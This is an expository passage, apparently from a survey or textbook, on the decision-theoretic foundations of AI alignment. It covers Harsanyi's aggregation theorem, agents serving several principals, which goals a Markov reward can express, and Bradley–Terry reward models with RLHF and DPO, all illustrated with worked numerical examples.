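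Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 is common, but it treats someone with little at stake as though they cared as much as someone whose livelihood depends on the result. The theorem gives no reason to prefer this convention to any other. In the example, the weights came from the group's judgement about one parcel arriving and the other getting lost, and the designer has to supply that judgement.

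The theorem still makes her job easier. The weights on these scales must add up to 1, so she has to choose only one weight for two people and nine for ten, however many outcomes there are. If she can't settle on exact weights, she could use several sets of weights and let the machine leave some options unranked. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon prove a version of the theorem for this kind of case in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. In their version, the individuals and the group may leave some options unranked, and the group's preferences correspond to a set of weighting rules.

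### Tossing a coin for one prize

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may have good reason to violate independence. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* describes a version of his objection in which a parent has one indivisible gift and two children. The parent may think it equally good for either child to get the gift, but strictly prefer to toss a coin. Independence implies that a coin flip between two equally good outcomes can't be better than either of them.

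Critics reply that if tossing a coin is fairer than choosing a child, it would seem fairer to toss it again after it lands, so the parent would never hand over the gift. The parent could say that each child has already had a fair chance, but then the value of an outcome depends on how it came about.

We could therefore count "Ann gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the gift because her parent chose her" as different outcomes. This removes the conflict with independence, but Pareto indifference still applies, so if neither child cares how the parent decided, the group can't care either. The theorem thus allows a group to value fair procedures only if some of its members do.

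Suppose a robot can make only one delivery a day, and a delivery is worth 0.51 to Ann and 0.50 to Bob on the group's scale. If the robot maximises the sum separately each day, it will serve Ann every day. A designer who dislikes this could include fairness or past deliveries in the outcomes, or require the robot to draw lots.

### Options that no weights select

Engineers often use the same formula for a single user with several objectives, such as speed and safety. They multiply an option's score on each objective by a weight, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total.

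Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. None of them dominates another. If the first objective has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no weights select (4, 4). If the third option scored (6, 6) instead, it would beat or tie with the other two whenever w is from 0.4 to 0.6.

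If the machine may choose by lottery, (4, 4) no longer looks like a reasonable compromise, because a coin flip between the first two options averages (5, 5), which is better on both objectives. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that if an agent can mix its policies at random, every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum of expected utilities. The attainable pairs of averages form a convex shape, and some straight line touches it at any undominated point. The paper also states the converse, that every policy maximising such a sum is undominated, but this needs positive weights or a rule for ties. If the second objective has weight zero, (10, 0) ties with (10, 5), which dominates it.

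But the coin flip never produces (5, 5), and half the time it produces a robot with a safety score of zero. If the engineer would rather have (4, 4), her scores aren't utilities of the kind the theorem requires. She could first take the square root of each score, which gives about (3.16, 0), (0, 3.16) and (2, 2). The third option then wins with equal weights. So the choice depends on how she measures each objective as well as on the weights, and she can't discover this by tuning only the weights.

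Some methods search for weights during training. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) proves that its algorithm reaches a "Pareto stationary point", which it defines as a point where suitable weights exist. Pareto stationarity is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be undominated. It concerns only small changes to the model, so the final model may not have the highest weighted sum overall.

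Fixing the weights during training can also produce worse results for users whose priorities later differ from those weights. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that training on one set of weights concentrates a language model on answers that score well under those weights. Suppose a developer gives the first objective a weight of 0.9, so the model learns to produce only (10, 0). For a user who gives that objective a weight of 0.1, this answer is worth 1, while (0, 10) would have been worth 9. The paper compares this kind of training with an idealised system that keeps a wider range of answers and selects one after receiving the user's weights. If the objective is stable and matches the training reward, ordinary training improves the results.

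### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities in each lottery. Critch and Russell drop this assumption and study an agent that acts for several principals, the people or organisations it serves.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

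A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't give each of them 27. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake. Outside that range, it always gives the whole cake to the same person, whatever the colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to one person, but no way of breaking the tie gives each of them 27.

Critch and Russell prove that the weights must instead shift towards the principal who predicted the observations better. The robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the robot has observed. Suppose the weights start equal, and an event occurs that one principal gave a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3. The products are 0.45 and 0.15, which rescale to new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the cake example, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1 when the cake is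 red. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

The rule follows from how each principal evaluates a complete policy. Alice multiplies the value of what happens after a red cake by her probability of a red cake, and Bob does the same with his. These probabilities remain in the weighted sum when the robot decides what to do with a red cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

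This result helps designers build the robot because the robot can solve an ordinary planning problem. It plans as though a hidden coin flip had placed it either in a world that matches Alice's beliefs, where only her utility counts, or in one that matches Bob's, where only his does. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) later built a simple agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

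The shifts can quickly become extreme. After ten independent events, each of which one principal had given a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.3, the first has about 59,000 times the weight of the second. The second agreed to this only because they expected different observations.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) gives a reason to doubt that the robot should respect such agreements. In one example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some welcome the bridge because they expect it to end their traditional way of life. The others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only slightly more convenience. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, because people agree on the option for conflicting reasons. In his view, their agreement gives an outside observer no reason to build the bridge.

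The cake policy has the same structure. Alice wants to get the cake and thinks she probably will, while Bob wants the opposite outcome and thinks that is likely. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article, gives a more serious example, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

Mongin also discusses an impossibility theorem for groups whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes. The observer must satisfy Savage's axioms, and so has a single probability function and a single utility function. If the observer must also share every strict preference that all the members hold, the observer has to copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utilities. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such observer exists. The cake robot avoids this result because the value it places on giving Alice the cake depends on the colour, which Savage's axioms don't allow.

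Another option is to respect agreement only when people also agree on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) credits this idea to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, who showed in 2004 that it leads to a fixed weighted sum of utilities and a weighted average of beliefs. With equal weights in both, the robot assigns a 50% probability to a red cake and always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. Alice and Bob each expect 20, though both would have preferred the bet. The choice between the two Pareto conditions therefore changes what the robot does.

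Averaging beliefs can also give the wrong answer. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls, and neither sees the other's. Each reports that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd. A person would report this only after drawing a white ball, so an observer should conclude that both drew white and the total is even. A machine that averaged the two reports would wrongly conclude that the total is probably odd, so it would do better to ask what each person saw.

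Restricting agreement to people with the same beliefs is also harder when beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) gives an example in which two politicians accept the same set of probabilities but have different tastes. They can still agree on a reform for conflicting reasons, because each relies on a different probability from the set.

Whether shifting weights are desirable depends on what the system is for. Critch and Russell hope to make shared AI systems attractive enough that countries won't race to build separate ones, and a policy that each side expects to benefit from may help. But once the cake turns out to be green, Alice gains nothing by keeping the agreement, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals have to remain willing to uphold a contract after its bets are settled. Shifting weights may be acceptable for two companies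 that know they are betting, but they are a poor rule for a public service, which shouldn't neglect people for having made bad predictions.

### Recent uses in alignment

Recent work in machine learning often cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add up utilities. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use it to justify average utility as the target when developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. They show that the usual method can miss this target. If 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an answer and 30% lose 10, the average is −2.3, but the usual method still favours the answer.

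The theorem supports only part of this target. Aouad and colleagues estimate utilities from choices between definite answers, not lotteries, and give everyone the same weight. Their model makes people's utilities comparable by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Someone who always chooses the same way therefore seems to care a great deal, though they may just be careful. The equal-noise assumption may be reasonable, but Harsanyi's axioms don't imply it.

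*Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as showing that a positive weighted sum is the only acceptable rule. It then uses a rule whose weights depend on people's utilities for the option and can favour whoever is worse off. Suppose the worse-off person has weight 0.7 and the better-off person 0.3. Then options that give two people utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10) each score 3, while (4, 4) scores 4 and wins. No fixed weights could select (4, 4), so Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support this rule. It may be a good rule for people who care about equality, but they have to defend it on that basis, not by citing the theorem.

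In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a user consults several AI systems with different goals. The paper assumes that her utility is close to a weighted sum of theirs, with no negative weights. It doesn't derive this from Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem suggests a way to test whether an exact fit is possible. Weights that fit exactly exist if and only if she never strictly prefers one lottery to another that every system ranks at least as high.

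*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the Pareto condition nearly holds, the group's utility is nearly a weighted sum. The test would still have to cover lotteries over the outcomes the user cares about, including any on which all the systems share a mistaken goal.

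## Which goals a reward function can express

A weighted sum of utilities ranks whole histories, but reinforcement learning trains an agent with a reward at every step. To use reinforcement learning, a designer has to turn her ranking into rewards, and many researchers assume she always can. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, called this assumption the reward hypothesis. It says that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling and colleagues note that if we also accepted the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

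### A version that is always true

Suppose the designer's preferences over histories satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so that she has a utility function u. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step t after a history h as the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h),

where h·t is the history h followed by t. If loading a parcel raises the utility from 0 to 0.2, driving raises it to 0.5 and delivering raises it to 1, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. They always add up to the utility of the whole history.

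In this form the hypothesis holds for every goal that satisfies the axioms, however foolish. It even covers the twitching robot, because Shah's construction gives any policy a utility function over histories. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. With ten kinds of step there are 10²⁰ possible histories of twenty steps, and the next reward could differ after each. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

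### Rewards that depend only on the latest step

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee that such a reward exists.

The axiom is simplest when there is no discounting. Suppose a robot has a 50% chance of delivering a parcel and a 50% chance of losing it, and we have to add a minute's wait to the start of one of these two histories. The axiom requires us to be indifferent about which, even if delivering is far better than losing, because the chance of waiting is 50% either way.

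In general, each step t has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1. If one history is better than another by some amount, putting t in front of both must multiply that amount by γ(t). The discount can vary from step to step, but for a given step it must be the same for every pair of histories.

The musician who wants to play a whole piece violates this axiom. If she hasn't played the rest, the last note is no better to her than silence, so the difference in value between them is zero, and multiplying it by a discount leaves it at zero. But after she has played everything else, she cares very much about the last note.

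The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give a utility function with

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

We derive this formula by setting the utility of the empty history to 0 and applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history. Under this axiom, a lottery between t·h and the empty history at odds of 1 to γ(t) is exactly as good as a lottery between t alone and h at the same odds. Equating their expected utilities gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step alone.

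Their algorithm recovers r and γ from the designer's preferences. It sorts a list containing the empty history, each possible step, and each step done twice. For each history, it then finds the probability at which the designer would be indifferent between that history and a gamble between the best and worst ones. If a step is worth 2 by itself and 3.8 when repeated, its reward is 2 and its discount is 0.9, because 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. (Repeating a step worth 0 doesn't reveal its discount, so the designer would have to try it before a step with a nonzero value.) For ten kinds of step, the list has only 21 entries, however long the robot runs.

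In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already shown how increasingly strong conditions simplify the utility function. The weakest, memorylessness, requires that the past not affect how the agent ranks possible futures. Bowling and colleagues prove that memorylessness is equivalent to their fifth axiom if discounts are allowed to exceed 1.

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a history | Numbers needed |
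|---|---|---|
| None | Any function of the whole history | One per history |
| Memorylessness | Rewards, with each step also multiplying the value of what follows | Two per kind of step |
| Additivity | The sum of the rewards | One per kind of step |
| Path-obliviousness | The difference between a score for the last state and one for the first | One per state |

Each condition rules out preferences that the one above it allows and leaves the designer with less to specify. The claim that a goal is a reward function adds nothing to the four axioms unless we restrict the form of the function.

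### Taking a different road each time

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The smallest example has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state.

Suppose a robot works a morning shift and an evening shift, and can take either the north or the south road on each. Evening follows morning whichever road the robot takes. The owner wants it to use both roads every day, in either order. Let the rewards be a for north and b for south in the morning, and c for north and d for south in the evening.

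| Morning, evening | Acceptable? | Reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| North, south | Yes | a + d |
| South, north | Yes | b + c |
| North, north | No | a + c |
| South, south | No | b + d |

The two acceptable policies have a combined reward of a + b + c + d, as do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of a, b, c and d can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the morning rewards by one number and the evening rewards by another, and these numbers are the same for all four policies.

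Abel and colleagues report that the task remains inexpressible even if the robot's actions affect which state comes next. This follows from the standard fact that, under a Markov reward, any policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in a single state. Changing one action in an acceptable policy always gives an unacceptable one. If both acceptable policies earned more reward than the others, neither could be improved this way, so both would be optimal. Both roads would then be optimal on both shifts, which would make the unacceptable policies optimal too.

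The owner wants the robot to go south in the evening if it took the north road in the morning, and north if it took the south road. The fifth axiom excludes this goal because a discount can shrink or remove the difference in value between two evenings, but can't reverse it.

We can fix the problem by letting the robot remember which road it took last. The reward is then 1 if it switches roads and 0 if it doesn't, so both acceptable policies earn 1 on every shift after the first and the others earn nothing. The robot now has four situations to learn about instead of two, because each shift can follow either road. Remembering its last ten choices would multiply the number of situations by 1,024. The designer can avoid much of this growth by storing only the information used to compute the reward, and Bowling and colleagues suggest doing so with a small finite-state machine.

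### One good policy or a complete ranking

The owner may not need the memory. If she gives a reward of 1 for going north in the morning and 1 for going south in the evening, the best policy earns 2 and is acceptable. The other acceptable policy earns 0, less than the two unacceptable ones, which earn 1 each. But this makes no difference if the robot learns the best policy.

A Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, assign a reward of 0 to the action the policy takes in each state and −1 to every other action. This is close to Shah's construction, with states in place of histories. The restriction to Markov rewards therefore excludes very little if the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal.

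Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it puts all policies in the right order. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. This standard makes sense for a robot that will still be making mistakes when a company starts using it, though it may be stricter than necessary for a small problem that a computer can solve exactly.

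Abel and colleagues also study tasks that fall between one policy and a complete ranking, such as a set of acceptable policies. Suppose the owner only wants the robot to take the north road at least once a day. A reward of 1 for every trip on the north road gives the three acceptable policies totals of 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one a total of 0. But she can't choose rewards that make the three equally good and still better than the fourth. If the acceptable totals a + c, a + d and b + c are all equal, then the unacceptable total b + d equals them too.

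Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. It calculates how often each policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later visits. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies times the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards, and standard software can solve these inequalities together. The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action.

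They then tried the algorithm on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and in nearly every setting some sets had no suitable reward. Larger sets were harder to express, and so were sets whose policies had less in common. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to rare puzzles. However, randomly chosen sets of policies aren't much like the tasks people want done, so we can't infer from these results how often the problem arises in practice.

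In another experiment, an agent learned to cross a small grid that contained a goal and a fire. It slipped sideways 35% of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious and relied on slipping to make progress when the agent was next to the fire. The agent quickly learned one of them from the algorithm's reward. The usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to a slightly different policy, which isn't necessarily worse but isn't what the designer asked for.

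### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate prove a result for several objectives that resembles Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a designer has a reward for each objective and a rule for ranking policies by their expected total of each reward. A single Markov reward can give the same ranking only if the rule ranks policies by a weighted sum of those totals. Harsanyi's condition applies to every lottery over outcomes, while theirs applies only to those that policies can produce in a given environment.

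Apart from special cases, a Markov reward can't express the goals of doing as well as possible on the worst objective, meeting as many targets as possible, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a threshold. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step and has to make the smaller total as large as possible. Its best choice depends on what it has already collected, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

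Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages also conflict with the original four axioms. In a similar example, a company wants its robot to make as many deliveries as possible, with an average of no more than one scratched parcel per day. The slow road gives 10 deliveries and 1 scratch, and the shortcut gives 16 deliveries and 2 scratches, so the company prefers the slow road. If a coin toss keeps the robot in its depot half the time, with no deliveries and no scratches, the slow road averages 5 deliveries and half a scratch, and the shortcut averages 8 deliveries and 1 scratch. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers the shortcut, which violates independence.

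This criticism of the company's rule seems fair, because the robot's choice of road after it leaves the depot depends on whether a coin toss could have kept it inside. But the company may have good reasons for the limit, such as an insurance contract that specifies an average.

Limits can also express tasks that a single reward can't. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), any set of deterministic policies has a set of several Markov rewards that can characterise it. For the robot with two shifts, one reward could count trips on the north road and another trips on the south road, with a minimum average of one per day for each. Of the deterministic policies, only the two acceptable ones meet both limits. However, a robot that picks its road by coin toss on every shift also meets them, even though it takes the same road twice on half of all days.

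### Objectives that discount the future differently

Adding rewards together can fail even if the designer accepts a weighted sum. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can work or play at each step. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5 per step, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

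| Plan | Total value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. If it keeps choosing this way, it ends up with the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves a general limit on combining objectives that may have different discounts. Suppose each objective satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is time-consistent, meaning that what it ranks highest for tomorrow is still what it ranks highest when tomorrow comes. Then no method of combining the objectives can guarantee that the combined preferences also meet these conditions, satisfy Pareto indifference and give every objective some influence. If the discounts are equal, an ordinary weighted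 sum works.

The solution is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount after every step. After the agent has played once, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again before working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work. The agent stores only one extra number per objective, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

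This makes the agent stick to its original plan, which isn't always desirable. If the objectives belong to different generations of people, the first generation decides for all the others. Pitis suggests letting the influence of old weights fade. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the original standard, this schedule is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 for the original plan.

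### Caution about risk

A cautious designer might prefer a certain total reward of 5 to a 50% chance of 11. Economists usually describe this caution with a utility function that rises more slowly as the total increases, such as the square root. Skalse and Abate show that the designer can't build this caution into a Markov reward when the discount is 0.5 or more, as it almost always is in practice. If two Markov rewards rank all possible infinite runs in the same order, one's total is always a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. This rules out a second reward whose total is the square root, logarithm or any other curved function of the first.

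The designer's preferences still satisfy the first four axioms, so she can use the history-based reward from the start of this section. Without discounting, the only information this reward needs from the history is the total so far. Under the square-root rule, gaining 9 raises the utility of a robot that has nothing by 3, but raises the utility of a robot that already has 16 by only 1, from 4 to 5.

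If an environment has only one route to each state, the state identifies the history, so a Markov reward can produce any transformation of the total without extra memory. But the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the same reward might not work in another environment.

If a goal penalises variance in total reward, the best action can depend on rewards the agent has already received. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what it received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent must remember the first reward to follow it.

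With that memory, a reward can make this policy optimal, but no reward can rank all policies by average and variance. At a penalty of exactly 2, both policies score 1. A coin flip between them gives a total of 1 three-quarters of the time and 2 otherwise. That scores 0.875, so this ranking violates independence.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work by Bernardo Ávila Pires and co-authors that covers more goals of this kind. The agents in that work keep a "stock", a running record of past rewards, and consider the whole distribution of possible totals, not only its average. One possible goal is to keep a total within a certain range.

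### Goals about what the robot could do

A designer may also want her robot always to be able to return to where it started, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, because they concern what is possible. If she knows the building, she can express this goal with an ordinary reward that penalises the robot for entering any room with no way back. But no single ordinary reward expresses the goal in every building, because those rooms differ from one building to another.

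Abel and colleagues found a related problem in a simpler task. They considered two environments. In one, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it, and in the other, the effects are swapped. If rewards depend only on the state, the designer can express her task in each environment separately, but no single reward function expresses it in both.

This seriously limits anyone who trains a robot in a simulator and then uses it elsewhere. Skalse and Abate outline an alternative in which the agent learns to estimate how easily it could get back from each state, and its reward depends on that estimate. They left building and testing it to future work.

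### Outcomes that nothing can outweigh

Some designers want safety to take absolute priority over other goals. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes such preferences by dropping the continuity axiom. It builds on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying the other three axioms can be represented by a list of utilities in order of priority. An agent compares options by the expected value of the first utility and uses the second only to break ties.

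They then assume a single kind of outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough: the probability of staying safe and the expected reward. In their example, the agent gives up a high reward on the right because going left is safer. When both directions are equally safe, it goes right.

In practice, two actions rarely carry exactly the same risk. A delivery robot is slightly more likely to injure someone on the road than in its depot, so it would never leave. Treating tiny differences in risk as ties would let it leave, but such ties aren't transitive, since many small differences can add up to a large one. The method suits problems where many options are perfectly safe, such as a program that must never delete a file and should otherwise run as fast as possible.

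### Comparing goal languages

Abel and Ho compare these approaches as languages for describing goals. They separate the form of a description from its meaning, which they take to be a ranking of policies. A language that can describe more goals may be harder to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it.

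The table gives a selection from their comparison. The computational entries for constrained and lexicographic goals come from Shakerinava and colleagues.

| Goal language | Goals it can express | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | The baseline | Supports dynamic programming |
| Distribution of total reward | Same as the baseline | Can help agents generalise |
| Average reward per step | More | Harder than with discounted reward |
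| Constrained rewards | More | Best policies lose useful properties |
| Lexicographic rewards | More | Best policies keep many of these properties |
| Satisficing (reaching a good-enough level) | More | Unknown |
| Temporal logic | More, including the order of events | Goals are logical statements |
| Programs that produce rewards | More, including goals built from other goals | Depends on the program |

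The baseline here seems to be discounted reward. Bowling and colleagues define Markov reward more broadly, and their theorem already covers average reward.

Abel and Ho also argue that a goal is more useful than a description of behaviour, because we can combine it with other goals. In one of their examples, a rat knows one route that collects a large piece of cheese and a small piece on the left, and another that collects the large piece and a small piece on the right. If it averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the large piece and miss both small ones, but if it combines the goals and then plans a route, it can collect all three.

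The owner of the robot with two shifts could state her goal in temporal logic as "never take the same road twice in a row". This is easier to write and check than a table of rewards. But to train the robot, engineers often turn such a formula into a reward machine, which tracks the events in the formula. The machine would have to store the last road taken, as the enlarged state did.

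## Fitting one reward function to many people's comparisons

The owner of the delivery robot can state her goal as a rule because she knows exactly what she wants. Nobody has a rule for a helpful answer or a tactful letter, but most people can say which of two letters they prefer. Developers of language models therefore collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a learned function that scores each response. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

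In 2017, Paul Christiano and co-authors fitted a reward function to people's choices between short video clips and used it to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. In 2022, Long Ouyang and co-authors applied the same method to the language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of their trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

Developers now also use rewards that a program can check, such as whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it described using automatic checks for maths and code, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) still treats comparisons as the typical feedback for open-ended tasks, where nobody can fully specify good behaviour in advance. Companies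 publish too little about their training to show how much it relies on each kind of reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response x to response y:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

Here r is the reward, and the formula is a logistic function of the difference between two rewards. The odds of choosing x over y are e^(r(x) − r(y)). Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 0.69 gives odds of 2 to 1, and a difference of 1.39 gives 4 to 1.

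Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured the gaps between utilities by asking about gambles, while Bradley and Terry measured them by how often people choose the option with lower utility. If everyone always chose x over y, no finite gap between the utilities of x and y would be large enough to fit those choices.

The model has its own representation theorem. If all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, suitable rewards exist if and only if the odds around every cycle multiply to 1. For example, if A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. The condition is necessary because the reward differences around a cycle sum to 0. It is sufficient because we can give one response a reward of 0 and every other response the logarithm of its odds of beating that one.

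This excludes a lot. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, but only nine reward differences are free to vary.

### Three groups in a cycle

Suppose a third of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is transitive, but two thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so they multiply to 8, but a single reward function can fit them only if they multiply to 1. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make the same point with logarithms, which add up to 3 log 2 instead of the required 0.

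A developer can still fit the model by choosing the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log P(preferred over rejected). If she samples all pairs equally often, relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the data unchanged. Only one set of reward differences fits best, so the relabelling must leave those differences unchanged too, which is possible only if all three rewards are equal. The fitted model then predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin.

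A weaker requirement is that the reward put the majority's choice first in each pair, without predicting the size of the majority. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, all at 2 to 1. The Bradley–Terry condition fails because it requires A to beat C at 4 to 1. The fitted rewards still have the right order, but they predict majorities of about 61% for the first two pairs and 72% for the last, when all three are actually 67%.

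If three people each rank three responses at random, their majority preferences form a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%. Liu and colleagues show that with three or more labellers, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. This still holds if some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

These probabilities come from assumed models of how people form rankings, not from measured preference data. A cycle may also do little harm. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so a reward function can still identify the best response.

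The number of cycles also depends on which responses the reward model can tell apart. Dong and colleagues split the model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from treating different responses as the same, and it shrinks as the model represents responses in more detail. The second comes from comparisons that no single reward function can fit, and it tends to grow as more detail exposes more cycles. In experiments that included three real preference datasets, the sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

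This seems to be the reverse of what happened with Maurice, who escaped his cycle by describing the outcomes more finely, so that staying at home counted as a different outcome depending on the alternative. Here, a response counts as the same outcome in every comparison. If its score could depend on the response it was compared with, the scores could fit any set of probabilities.

### Direct preference optimisation

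RLHF usually has a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the language model before this stage of training. If π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

over the new model's own responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

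The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 20% of the time and answer B 80%, and people prefer A at odds of 3 to 1. With β = 1, the odds of giving A rise from 1/4 to 3/4, so the model gives A 43% of the time. With β = 0.5, the odds rise to 9/4, so the model gives A 69% of the time.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run this calculation backwards. Take any policy π* that gives positive probability to every response the reference model might give. It is optimal for the reward

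r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This holds because substituting the reward into the objective leaves the average of β log(π*/π) over π's responses, which is 0 if π equals π* and negative for any other policy. We can also add any term that depends only on the prompt without changing which policy is best, because it changes the score of every response to that prompt equally.

So every such policy maximises some reward minus the penalty, much as every policy maximises some utility function in Shah's construction. But Shah starts from a known policy, whereas Rafailov and colleagues start from people's comparisons, which are evidence about the reward, and want to find the policy. Their formula converts each candidate policy into a reward, and the Bradley–Terry model uses that reward to predict people's choices. The developer can then adjust the policy until the predictions fit the comparisons.

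The universality ensures that a search over policies doesn't miss any reward the model could have fitted. Because the penalty depends on the probabilities themselves, each reward has exactly one best policy, which can be random. The policy that fits the comparisons is therefore the one we would have searched for with reinforcement learning. The unknown prompt term cancels because people compare responses to the same prompt. The representation rules out nothing, and all the information about what people want comes from the comparisons.

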